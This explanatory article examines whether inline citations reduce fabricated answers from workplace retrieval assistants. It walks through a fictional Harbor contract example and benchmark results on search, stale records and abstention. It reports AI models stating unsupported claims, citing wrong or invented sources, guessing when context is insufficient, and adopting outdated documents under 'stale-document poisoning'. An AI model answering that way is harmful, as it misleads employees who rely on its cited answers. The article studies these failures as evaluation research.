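# Do Inline Source Citations Reduce Fabricated Answers in Workplace Retrieval Assistants?

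## What is a workplace retrieval assistant, and what counts as a fabricated answer?

A workplace retrieval assistant is software that answers employees' questions from their company's own records, such as chat messages, documents, support tickets and email. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches the records and gives the passages it finds to a large language model, which writes the answer. These assistants usually add inline citations, which are markers beside a sentence that point to the message, document or passage offered as support. Vendors often present citations as a safeguard against made-up answers. Whether citations provide that safeguard depends on what counts as "made-up" and on who or what checks the answers.

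Slack, the workplace messaging service, puts AI answers at the top of its search results. According to Slack's guide, an employee can hover over a citation to preview the source message or file, or click to open it. Employees with access to Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, now get their search answers from Slackbot. Microsoft 365 Copilot does a similar job across Microsoft's office applications. It places citations next to the text they belong to, with a full list of sources behind a button at the bottom. Claude, Anthropic's model, also works inside Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the current version in June to replace the older Claude in Slack app. An employee tags Claude in a channel, and Claude searches the channel's history or any documents an administrator has connected. According to Anthropic's *Find answers in your docs*, the reply always comes with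 its source.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a company rents warehouse space from a supplier named Harbor, and its workspace holds three records about the deal. (The company, the supplier and the records are fictional.)

- A chat message from March 2024, in which a colleague wrote that Harbor "renews June 30."
- The contract that both companies signed in January 2026, after renegotiating. It renews every September 30 unless one side gives 60 days' notice.
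- A draft of that contract from December 2025, nearly identical to the signed file except that the renewal date is October 31.

An employee asks, "When does the Harbor contract renew?" The right answer is September 30, with a marker that leads to the signed contract.

The assistant begins with a search. According to Slack's security page, the company's own ranking models find and sort the most relevant information, and Slack then sends that material to the language model along with the request. Ranking and access permissions determine which records reach the model. Here, all three Harbor records reach it.

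Next, the software places the passages in the prompt, the text the model works from. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, compares this to an open-book exam. Without retrieval, the model would have only what it learned in training, which includes nothing about Harbor's contract.

The prompt also has to tell the model to cite. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) published the full prompt they used for a research benchmark, not a workplace product. They split their documents into 100-word passages and gave each passage in the prompt a number and a title. They instructed the model to answer "using only the provided search results", to cite a source for every factual claim, and to cite one to three documents in each sentence. They kept the passages short partly because people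 can check them more easily than whole web pages. Similarly, an office worker can check a link to one chat message in seconds but may need a while to check a link to a forty-page contract.

The model then writes that the Harbor contract renews on September 30 and adds the number 2, for the second passage. The product's software turns that number into a link. This is generation-time citation, meaning that the model writes the markers while it writes the answer. The number is generated text, just as the date is, and nothing in the steps so far compares the sentence with passage 2 to see whether they agree. (Other systems use post-hoc citation, which matches sources to sentences after the answer exists.)

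Some products also process the model's response before the employee sees it. According to Microsoft's transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product receives the employee's prompt, adds company data to it and sends it to the model, then processes the response and returns it to the application. That processing includes further look-ups in the company's data, as well as security and compliance checks. Microsoft still lists ungrounded content among the product's limitations.

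Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* defines grounding as connecting a response to real information, such as an employee's files and emails. A claim is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are wrong. An assistant that reads the 2024 chat message and answers "June 30" has made a grounded claim, even though the date is wrong.

### Four failures that share a name

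People call nearly everything that goes wrong in this process "hallucination". Slack applies the word to responses that are factually inaccurate or that make no sense in the conversation. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations into six types, including outdated answers, overconfident answers and answers that stray from the user's instructions. Definitions this broad are useful for some purposes, such as collecting complaints about a product, but they make it very hard to test whether citations help, because citations might greatly reduce one kind of error and not affect another.

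Four failures matter most for citations, and the Harbor question can produce all of them.

| Failure | What the answer states | Where the marker points | Do the retrieved records support the claim? | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The price rises 5% at renewal | Signed contract | No | No |
| Wrong source | The contract renews September 30 | 2024 chat message | Yes | No |
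| Invented source | The contract renews September 30 | A "Harbor renewal memo" that does not exist | Yes | There is nothing to read |
| Bad record | The contract renews June 30 | 2024 chat message | Yes | Yes |

A fabricated answer contains at least one specific claim that nothing in the retrieved material supports, even if the rest of the answer is sound. The 5% price rise is such a claim, because none of the three records mentions a price rise. The answer would still be fabricated if the claim happened to be true, say because two managers had agreed on the rise by phone, since the assistant had no basis for it. The makers' advice gives some idea of when such claims appear. Microsoft warns that Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source. Slack warns that if Slackbot says "I don't know" and an employee asks it to try again without new instructions, it will probably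 hallucinate.

In the wrong-source case, the date is correct and the signed contract was among the retrieved passages, so the claim is grounded. But the answer lacks citation support, which requires the cited source to back the sentence. (Citation faithfulness is a separate property, which requires the model to have used the cited source in producing the sentence.) Magesh and colleagues call such answers "misgrounded". Their example is a true statement about the constitutional right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case. They count it as a hallucination because the answer falsely asserts that the source supports the statement. In the Harbor case, a careful employee who opens the link will find "June 30" and may well reject a correct answer.

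Invented sources are best documented on the open web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Those rates probably don't carry over directly to workplace assistants, because a model that can only cite numbered passages has less room to invent a source than one that writes out links or file names. Still, the problem occurs in workplaces too, and Slack has built a detector for it. Whether an answer with an invented source also counts as fabricated depends on whether the documents support its claim. In the example, the signed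 contract does contain the September 30 date, so only the memo is made up.

The bad record is the hardest of the four to notice. The assistant reports and cites the chat message accurately, but the employee still misses the deadline for giving notice or plans for the wrong one. The leftover draft could mislead the employee in the same way with its October 31 date. Microsoft acknowledges both problems. It says Copilot can give outdated answers from an earlier version of a file, and it advises employees to point Copilot to the right file when several are similar.

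In a similar legal example from Magesh and colleagues, the research tool Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law. It cited a real case that had not been overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues call this a hallucination too, because the statement of law is wrong. Under the narrower definition, it is not a fabrication, because the model reported what its source said. The narrower definition is more useful for judging citations, because a citation to an old chat message still correctly shows where the answer came from, and the remedy for a stale record is better search or filing.

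Sellers can also exploit the loose meaning of "hallucination", whether or not they intend to. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, which Magesh and colleagues found was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case with a genuine citation. At Thomson Reuters, a competitor, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible but false response. These products and statements date from 2023 and 2024, but a company choosing a workplace assistant today could reasonably ask which of the four failures a "hallucination-free" label rules out.

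### What a citation could do about it

An earlier version of Slack's security page included the question of how Slack AI prevents misleading information, or "hallucinations." Slack's first answer was citations, which let an employee jump to the original message and review it. Citations are a reasonable feature but an odd answer to a question about prevention, because an employee can click on one only after the model has written the sentence. The question on the current page refers instead to "irrelevant or incorrect information." Slack still lists citations first in its answer, and adds that it monitors the quality of its AI's output.

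"Citations reduce hallucination" can in fact mean three things, and the evidence is different for each.

Reducing fabricated answers can mean that the model writes fewer of them in the first place. Gao and colleagues proposed that a model made to cite would follow its passages more faithfully. In the Harbor case, the model would leave out the price rise because it had no passage to cite for it. An assistant with search and citations will probably fabricate less than a chatbot with neither, but the search may account for the whole difference. Slack's *Understanding Knowledge Retrieval and Why It's Valuable to Businesses* (2026) attributes an expected drop in hallucination to the connection with company data, which an assistant can have without showing citations. A fair test gives the same model the same passages in two conditions and asks for citations in only one.

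Citations can also help software remove fabrications after the model has written them, because a marker gives a program something to check. The simplest check is whether the source exists. Slack checks links to files and messages this way and replaces dead ones with a "Link not found" tag. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken addresses fell below 1% for all three (for GPT-5.1, from 16.0% to 0.6%). A smaller model did much worse because it ran the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. Slack avoids this problem because its software replaces dead links whatever the model does. Checking should also be easier in a workplace than on the web, because the company's system can look up its own files without a public archive.

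But a working link proves only that the source exists. The false price rise would pass a link check because it cites the signed contract, which is a real file. To catch it, a program has to compare the sentence with the cited passage, usually with an entailment judge, a second model that checks whether one text supports another. How well filtering works depends on how many fabrications the judge catches, how many it misses and how many good sentences it deletes. Even a perfect judge would let "June 30" through, because the chat message does support it.

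Finally, it can mean that readers catch the fabrications. The employee opens the contract, finds nothing about a 5% rise and discards the claim. This is the only one of the three that might also catch the bad record, if the employee notices that the chat message dates from 2024. But it takes a lot of effort because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a reader has to click through, understand the source, judge its authority and compare it with the answer. Slack suggests treating unfamiliar information as a probable hallucination, because its AI draws only on material the employee can already open. That is little help to someone who asked about the Harbor contract because they didn't know when it renews, since even the correct date would be unfamiliar to them.

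Testing this last claim requires watching people use cited answers, and the results could count against it. A reader who sees a citation but does not open it may trust the sentence more than if it had none. Magesh and colleagues made this complaint about the abortion answer, where they thought the citation served only to mislead the user about the answer's reliability.

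## How does the assistant choose its sources?

A citation can only point to a record that the assistant's search has already found. In the Harbor example, all three records reached the model, so it could pick the signed contract. A real workspace may hold hundreds of thousands of records, and the model might receive only ten or fifty of them, so the search largely determines what it can cite.

### From a question to a short list

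The assistant first turns the employee's question into a search query. Outside assistants can search Slack through an interface that Slack (2026) announced in February. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, the system extracts filters such as people, channels, dates and file types from questions in ordinary language. In one of Slack's examples, an employee asks where yesterday's conversation with Jason about reporting left off. The assistant looks up everyone called Jason, asks which one the employee means, searches yesterday's messages with that person and then fetches the whole thread.

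The phrasing of a query also determines which kind of search runs. On Slack plans that include semantic search (search by meaning), a query triggers it if it starts with a question word or ends with a question mark. Any other query runs a keyword search. "When does the Harbor contract renew?" and "Harbor contract renewal" can return different records.

Keyword search looks for documents that contain the query's words. Slack's version matches "plan" with "planning", but a search for "revenue" won't find "profit". If the signed Harbor file is titled "Warehouse Services Agreement" and never uses the word "contract", a keyword search for "contract" could miss it. Many systems score the matches with BM25, a standard formula that favors documents containing the query's rarer words, especially if those words appear often relative to the document's length.

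Semantic search usually relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The system converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows in space, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Semantic search can find a passage that says "agreement" when the question says "contract". Some systems run both keyword and semantic searches and combine the results.

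The search also has to leave out records that the employee isn't allowed to open. Slack filters its own messages and files this way at the time of the search. It checks which workspaces the employee belongs to for public channels, and the current list of members for private ones. A file is visible to the people who can see the channels or direct messages where someone shared it.

The assistant's sources also depend on where the employee asks. If an outside assistant calls Slack's search from a public channel, Slack returns results only from public channels, even when the employee belongs to private ones. A search from a private channel covers that channel and the public ones. An employee who asks about Harbor in a company-wide channel and again in the purchasing team's private channel could get two different dates, each with an accurate citation.

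These filters follow fixed rules, whereas *ARBITER* (2025) uses a language model to decide who may see what. It reports 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which is low for a task where each error either exposes a confidential file or hides one the employee is entitled to read.

Ranking then puts the permitted matches in order. An engineering post by Slack from about 2017 gives an unusually detailed account. A first pass sorted messages by a few signals that were cheap to compute, and a second pass re-sorted them using the full set. The most important signals included:

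- the message's age and how well its words matched the query
- how readily the searcher reads that author's messages
- how much priority the channel has for the searcher
- whether anyone had pinned the message, starred it or reacted with an emoji

Slack learned the weights from clicks. If a searcher skipped the first result and clicked the second, the model treated the differences between the two as evidence of relevance. The new ranking raised the share of searches that led to a click by 9%.

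Clicks are a sensible guide to what people want to read, but they are weak evidence of whether a message is still correct. A note from a close colleague with six thumbs-up reactions could outrank a contract uploaded by a stranger in the legal department, although the note's age would probably count against it. Slack's ranking has changed since then. Allen and Nyberg write in *How Slack AI Processes Billions of Messages to Reduce Information Overload* that the current answers use a custom system that combines Slack's search signals with AI reasoning. They say the main challenge is separating relevant from irrelevant messages in long threads.

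Finally, the system shortens the list to fit the prompt, which can leave out records needed for the answer. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated office records. When the search passed on ten records per question, it found only 41.3% of the records needed for the answers. With 100 records, it found 64.8%, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 52.6% to 75.9%. However, the smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-2B, did slightly worse with 100 records than with ten.

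### A central index or a live search

A central index copies records from every connected system into one searchable store before anyone asks a question. This makes searches fast and lets one ranking compare a chat message with a contract. But the copies can become outdated. If the legal team replaces a file this morning, the index may still hold yesterday's version and yesterday's list of who can read it.

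Live search, also called federated search, leaves the records where they are and queries each system when the employee asks. Slack indexes its own messages and files but searches outside systems live, beginning with Google Drive and GitHub. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that Slack sends the query to the other system's public search interface and does not store the results in its own database, though the app on the employee's computer may briefly cache some of them.

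Slack connects to outside sources through OAuth, a standard way for a person to let one service act for them in another. An administrator must first allow the source, and then each employee connects their own account. Slack requests only permission to read, and the outside system returns only what that employee could open there. For Slack's own data, the employee's access control list (the record of what they may see) limits what reaches the language model. Walker (2025), in *S.L.A.C.K. Realized*, likewise promises customers that a file an employee can't open in the connected app will not appear in Slack's search.

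Slack says that "staleness simply isn't possible" because it keeps no copies. A live search does fetch the current version of a file, but the information in that file can still be out of date. For example, a live search of Google Drive will fetch the December draft with the wrong renewal date still in it.

Live search also has drawbacks. The results depend on how well each outside system searches, and an employee who never connected Google Drive gets no results from Drive. In the Harbor case, a missing connection could leave the old chat message as the only source. Outside assistants that use Slack's interface have little choice but to search live, because Slack forbids them to store or copy the data they retrieve.

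### Letting the model search again

In the process described so far, the search runs once and the model works with whatever comes back. Agentic search lets the model look at the first results and decide what to do next. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a version that Microsoft built on top of its existing company search and was testing before release. The model has four tools:

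- **Search** covers the whole collection. The model can try up to five wordings of a query at once, and each wording returns up to ten short excerpts with titles, file names and file types.
- **Find** looks for particular words inside one document.
- **Open** shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
- **Summarize** frees up space during a long search. When the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the model must write down its reasoning so far and choose which sources to keep. The software then deletes the text of the others.

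Each search result gets a reference ID, which the model uses to open the document later. The software keeps track of these IDs throughout the search, including after a summary. The model can take up to 15 steps, then must answer with what it has. It made fewer than five tool calls per question on average.

For the Harbor question, the model might search for "Harbor renewal" and "warehouse agreement term" and get two nearly identical excerpts, one from a file with "draft" in its name. It could then open the other file and read the renewal clause. In trials by Suresh and colleagues, titles and file names helped the model tell similar excerpts apart.

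Their main result comes from BRIGHT, a benchmark of 861 difficult questions from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. They measured recall@1, the share of a question's relevant documents that the system ranks first. A single search scored 8.4%. With all four tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6% and GPT-5-mini 43.5%.

The 8.4% is a weak baseline because it comes from Microsoft's own search system, which gives up some quality for speed and scale. On the same questions, plain BM25 scored 11.4% and the best embedding model scored 27.8%. The improvement over a good single search is therefore closer to a doubling than to the sixfold gain in the headline figures. The improvement also required 2.6 times as many tokens per question.

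BRIGHT uses web pages about subjects such as biology and economics, with no office chat or access rules. It resembles office work in having long documents and questions that don't share the documents' wording. Two other tests are closer to office work. On 200 customer questions about help articles from the website builder Wix, the four-tool system with GPT-5-mini scored 0.96 for factuality, against 0.85 for embedding search and 0.83 for BM25. The system also correctly answered 92% of questions about company financial filings of around 140 pages each, compared with 94% when the same model received the right pages directly. This suggests agentic search could work well for a forty-page contract. The system did badly on the part of BRIGHT where each question had about seven relevant documents, so a question such as "Which of our suppliers renew this year?" may get an incomplete answer.

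### Tests on simulated company records

Companies rarely publish their internal messages, so researchers have built fictional ones. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company called Redwood Inference. The documents imitate nine sources, including Slack (275,000 messages and discussions), Gmail (120,000 emails), Google Drive, project tickets, sales records and meeting transcripts. Only 5,000 come from Confluence, the company's wiki, because companies usually have far more informal conversation than carefully maintained documentation. To make the collection messier, the researchers misfiled some documents, added off-topic ones and created near-duplicates with changed facts.

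The 500 test questions fall into ten categories, from simple look-ups to questions that require every relevant document or have contradictory sources. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers, using evidence found by one of three systems. The first was keyword search with BM25, and the second was vector search with an OpenAI embedding model. Each of these passed ten documents to GPT-5.4. The third was a shell agent, a model that explored the company's folders with ordinary command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

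| Result | Keyword search | Vector search | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 500 questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Expected facts included in the answer | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Needed documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Correct answers, questions with little shared wording (125) | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
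| Correct answers, conflicting records (20) | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Sun and colleagues removed the citations from the answers before a judge model graded them, so that the reference formatting would not bias the grades. The scores therefore reflect the choice of sources and the content of the answers, and they can't show whether adding citations helped. The number of irrelevant documents still matters for citations, because with either of the simpler searches, the model typically had to pick out the right source from mostly wrong ones.

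Embeddings did surprisingly badly. Sun and colleagues tried to favor them by designing questions that shared little wording with the documents, but keyword search still won. They suggest that embedding models learn mainly from public text such as web pages, Wikipedia and forums, which contains few internal codenames, support tickets or sales records. For example, if a company calls its new billing system "Kestrel", an embedding model has probably learned to place that word near birds, so a question about Kestrel may not land near the billing documents. Keyword search doesn't depend on the word's meaning because it only matches the letters.

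Company documents also tend to resemble each other. Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbors. It was 0.83 both in the simulated company and in real data from Onyx, the software company behind the benchmark, but 0.69 in a collection of web pages. When so many documents are similar, a small error in the embedding can push the right one out of the top ten results.

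The jargon explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by replacing the codenames with ordinary words and checking whether the gap closes. Sun and colleagues also tried only one embedding model and didn't test combining keyword and vector search. The result is a good reason for a company to keep keyword search, but it doesn't show that embeddings are useless in offices.

The shell agent's result seems to conflict with Microsoft's, since the shell agent gave fewer correct answers than a single keyword search. The results probably differ because the agents had different tools. Microsoft's agent could call a search engine that covered the whole collection, while the shell agent had to search half a million files with basic commands. Its answers did include more of the expected facts, perhaps because it could look through neighboring files once it had found a relevant one. Repeated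 searching seems to help most when each search is reasonably good.

HERB, an earlier benchmark from Slack's owner, Salesforce, helps separate failures of search from failures of reasoning. Choubey, Peng and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025). HERB simulates a software business with 530 employees and 39,190 records. It has 699 questions with no answer in the records and 815 answerable questions, which often need evidence from several places. To list everyone who reviewed a product plan, for example, a system has to find the plan, the Slack comments on it and the meeting where others gave feedback.

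The best agent averaged 32.96 out of 100, and the best standard system, which combined keyword and vector search, averaged 20.61. Choubey and colleagues then narrowed the task to the records about one product. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.86 when it had to search those records, 76.55 when it received all of them in its prompt, and 85.76 when it received only the records needed for the answer. The largest loss came from the search, although some errors remained even when the model had exactly the right records. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the same comparison can still help diagnose a workplace assistant. If its answers improve sharply when someone pastes in the right documents, the main problem is the search, and better citations won't fix it.

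### How an old record becomes a well-cited wrong answer

An assistant that finds records about the right subject may still use one that is out of date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that a company amends from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy has almost the same cosine similarity to both versions. The Harbor draft creates the same problem because the employee's question doesn't contain the date that distinguishes the draft from the signed contract. Keyword search can't separate them either, because both files contain the words in the question.

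Small differences in formatting or popularity could then rank the draft tenth and the contract eleventh. If the system passes only the top ten records to the model, the model answers "October 31" and cites the draft. As with the old chat message, the citation passes every check even though the date is wrong.

A model that receives both versions still has to choose the correct one. The benchmark by Lee and colleagues focuses on this problem. It simulates 30 projects in which people share results, notice mistakes and correct them, while the earlier messages and files stay in the workspace. Its 1,613 questions cover 7,140 records, which include charts and slides as well as text. With ten retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67.5% of simple look-up questions correctly, but only 36.3% of questions where sources disagreed and 32.5% of those about a particular point in a record's history. With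 50 records, accuracy on both of these harder question types rose to about 55%.

In one example, a team revises a memo about its interviews, correcting one count from 43 to 34 and adding a row with a value of 23. A page in the team's Notion workspace still lists 32. Asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 instead of 23. A citation to the memo would have led to a real, current file containing the number 34, so a hurried reader might well have accepted the answer.

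Lee and colleagues' results look much worse than those of Sun and colleagues, who found that keyword search led to correct answers on 90% of the questions about conflicting records. Sun and colleagues had only 20 such questions, all based on text and about the current value. Lee and colleagues had 424, some of which were about an earlier value or depended on charts. They also used embedding search, which did worse than keyword search on conflicts in Sun and colleagues' test too. An employee looking up the current renewal date faces something closer to Sun and colleagues' easier test, while one reconstructing what the company had agreed to last December faces Lee and colleagues' harder one.

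Models also tend to accept whatever the search returns. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the right answer had changed. For each question a model answered correctly without documents, they then gave it one outdated document. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. More capable models were also affected. One outdated document per question overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

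These were not workplace questions. An office search will often return the current record alongside the old one, which should make the error less common there. But the models in this experiment gave wrong answers even though they had learned the right ones in training. A model won't have learned the terms of Harbor's contract, so if it receives only the old message, it has nothing to check the message against. An instruction to answer only from the search results, like the one in Gao and colleagues' prompt, could make the error more likely.

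Showing the model a date helped little. In 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models' answers barely changed. Once the prompt stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. For Harbor, the label "March 2024" on the chat message may not be enough, but a note such as "replaced by the contract signed in January 2026" probably would be.

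Search systems can also try to remove old records before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking based on a document's relevance, its date, and signs that it had been replaced. This cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document higher. That could easily happen in an office if someone opens the Harbor draft in March to copy a paragraph and saves it again, making its "last modified" date later than the signed contract's.

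A more reliable approach is to record which version replaced which. *VersionRAG* (2025) indexes documents as a chain of versions and reached 94.4% accuracy on questions about software documents, beating ordinary search by 27 to 54 points. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a format for company knowledge files that lets an assistant use only the latest published version of each document, which would exclude the Harbor draft. In a small test without this rule, a keyword search that included archived files returned a retired standard when asked which error format a company's software should use, and the model confidently described it. This example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Across all 30 questions, the search that included the archive led to slightly more correct answers (93% against 90%), and the company that develops the format took part in the research.

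Both approaches work best for documents with clear versions. People don't issue new versions of chat messages, and the colleague who wrote "renews June 30" in 2024 had no reason to correct it after the new contract was signed. A company can set Slack to delete messages after a fixed period, which would eventually remove this one, but it would also delete old messages that are still correct.

### What a citation cannot repair

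If the search never finds the signed contract, no citation method can add it to the answer. Suppose someone uploaded the contract as scanned images. Slack's keyword search for outside assistants leaves out image files, so the model might receive only the chat message. It would answer "June 30" and cite the message accurately. The employee could open the link and read the whole thread without learning that a newer contract exists. Extra citations might not help either. If three colleagues repeated the date in 2024, the answer could have four sources that all go back to the same old contract.

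An agent may recover by searching again with different words, but a clear answer in a relevant message does little to prompt another search. An empty search result at least signals that something is missing, although the model may still invent an answer.

The problem is harder when permissions hide the correct source. If only the legal team can open the folder containing the signed contract, the assistant is right to leave the contract out of its answers to everyone else. A purchasing manager who asks about Harbor will get June 30 with a link to the chat message, while a lawyer will get September 30 with a link to the contract. The manager can't discover the mistake by searching manually, because the same permissions apply. The assistant could warn that it may not have seen every relevant record, but a more specific warning might reveal that a confidential file exists. To get the right date,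 the manager has to ask someone on the legal team or get access to the folder.

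## What happens when the workspace does not contain the answer?

The Harbor records settle the renewal date, but suppose an employee asks, "How much does the price go up when the Harbor contract renews?" None of the three records mentions a price rise. The assistant should abstain, which means saying that its sources don't contain the answer instead of giving one.

Search makes this harder because it rarely returns nothing. An embedding search always finds a nearest match, and a typical system passes the top ten records to the model whether or not any of them answers the question. Here the signed contract would probably rank near the top, since it concerns Harbor and renewal. The model then has a specific question, an official document on the right subject and an instruction to answer from it. Supply contracts often include a yearly increase, so the model can easily write "5%" and cite the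 contract for it.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives a similar example from Google's work on business search. Someone asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X", and the search finds documents about Project X that may not include those specifications.

### When is there enough information to answer?

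*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that are related to a question from passages that are enough to answer it. Context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so software can run it on a live question before the model writes anything. An entailment judge needs a finished sentence to compare with the source.

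The passages can also be sufficient to answer the question but wrong. The 2024 chat message alone is sufficient context for the renewal question because it supplies a date, so a sufficiency check does not detect stale records.

Passages that support several answers are sufficient only if they also show which one to choose. In one of the paper's examples, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A second sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that this Paris is in France. The three Harbor records give three dates, but they are sufficient if the model's input identifies one file as the signed contract and another as a draft.

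Sufficiency describes only the search results, which may not include everything in the workspace. The results usually don't show whether nobody recorded a price rise or the search missed the file that mentions one. "I found no price rise in these records" is therefore a safer reply than "There is no price rise."

### What models do with too little

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on public question sets rather than office records. For one test, they chose 115 difficult questions and had people judge whether the accompanying passages contained enough information to answer them. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for the other 52, although the insufficient passages often named the person or thing in the question. A grading model then sorted the responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table omits the right answers, which make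 up the rest of each total.

| Model | Sufficient context: wrong | Sufficient context: abstained | Insufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

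Every model abstained on at least half of the questions it lacked the information for, but every model also answered some of them wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate changed the most, from 3.2% when the information was sufficient to 36.5% when it was not. The insufficient group had only 52 questions, so each one accounts for about two percentage points, and small gaps between models mean little.

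These wrong answers aren't quite the same as fabricated ones. The grading model compared each response with a reference answer and didn't check whether the passages supported it. GPT-4o correctly answered 23.1% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, probably through a mixture of memory and lucky guesses, and many of those answers would still count as fabricated. An office assistant can rarely answer from memory, so it will be wrong more often when it answers without sufficient passages.

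Joren and colleagues think related text may make a model more likely to guess, because any context could raise the model's confidence. When given documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from abstaining on 100% of questions to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%.

But some of that fall is appropriate, because retrieval supplies information the model needs to answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that change over time. The supplied web pages were sufficient for 77.4% of them, so most of its abstentions should have become answers. The results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, also include wrong answers. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, adding documents cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its wrong answers fell only slightly, from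 63.6% to 59.4%, and the passages were insufficient for more than half of the questions.

A cleaner test would use only questions whose passages lack the answer, and compare the responses given with and without those passages. Until someone reports that comparison, the confidence explanation is reasonable but unproven. The wrong answers in the table occurred whether or not that explanation is correct.

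Newer models may well do better. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the simulated company described earlier, GPT-5.4 handled all 20 unanswerable questions correctly with each of the three search systems. That is encouraging, but a system that fabricated answers to one in ten such questions would still have about a 12% chance of handling all 20 correctly.

### How readily current models guess

There is much more data on how often current models guess when they have no documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and business. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones.

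The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong.

Rates vary widely among leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also varies with the effort setting, and Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort.

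A model that is seldom wrong can still have a high rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

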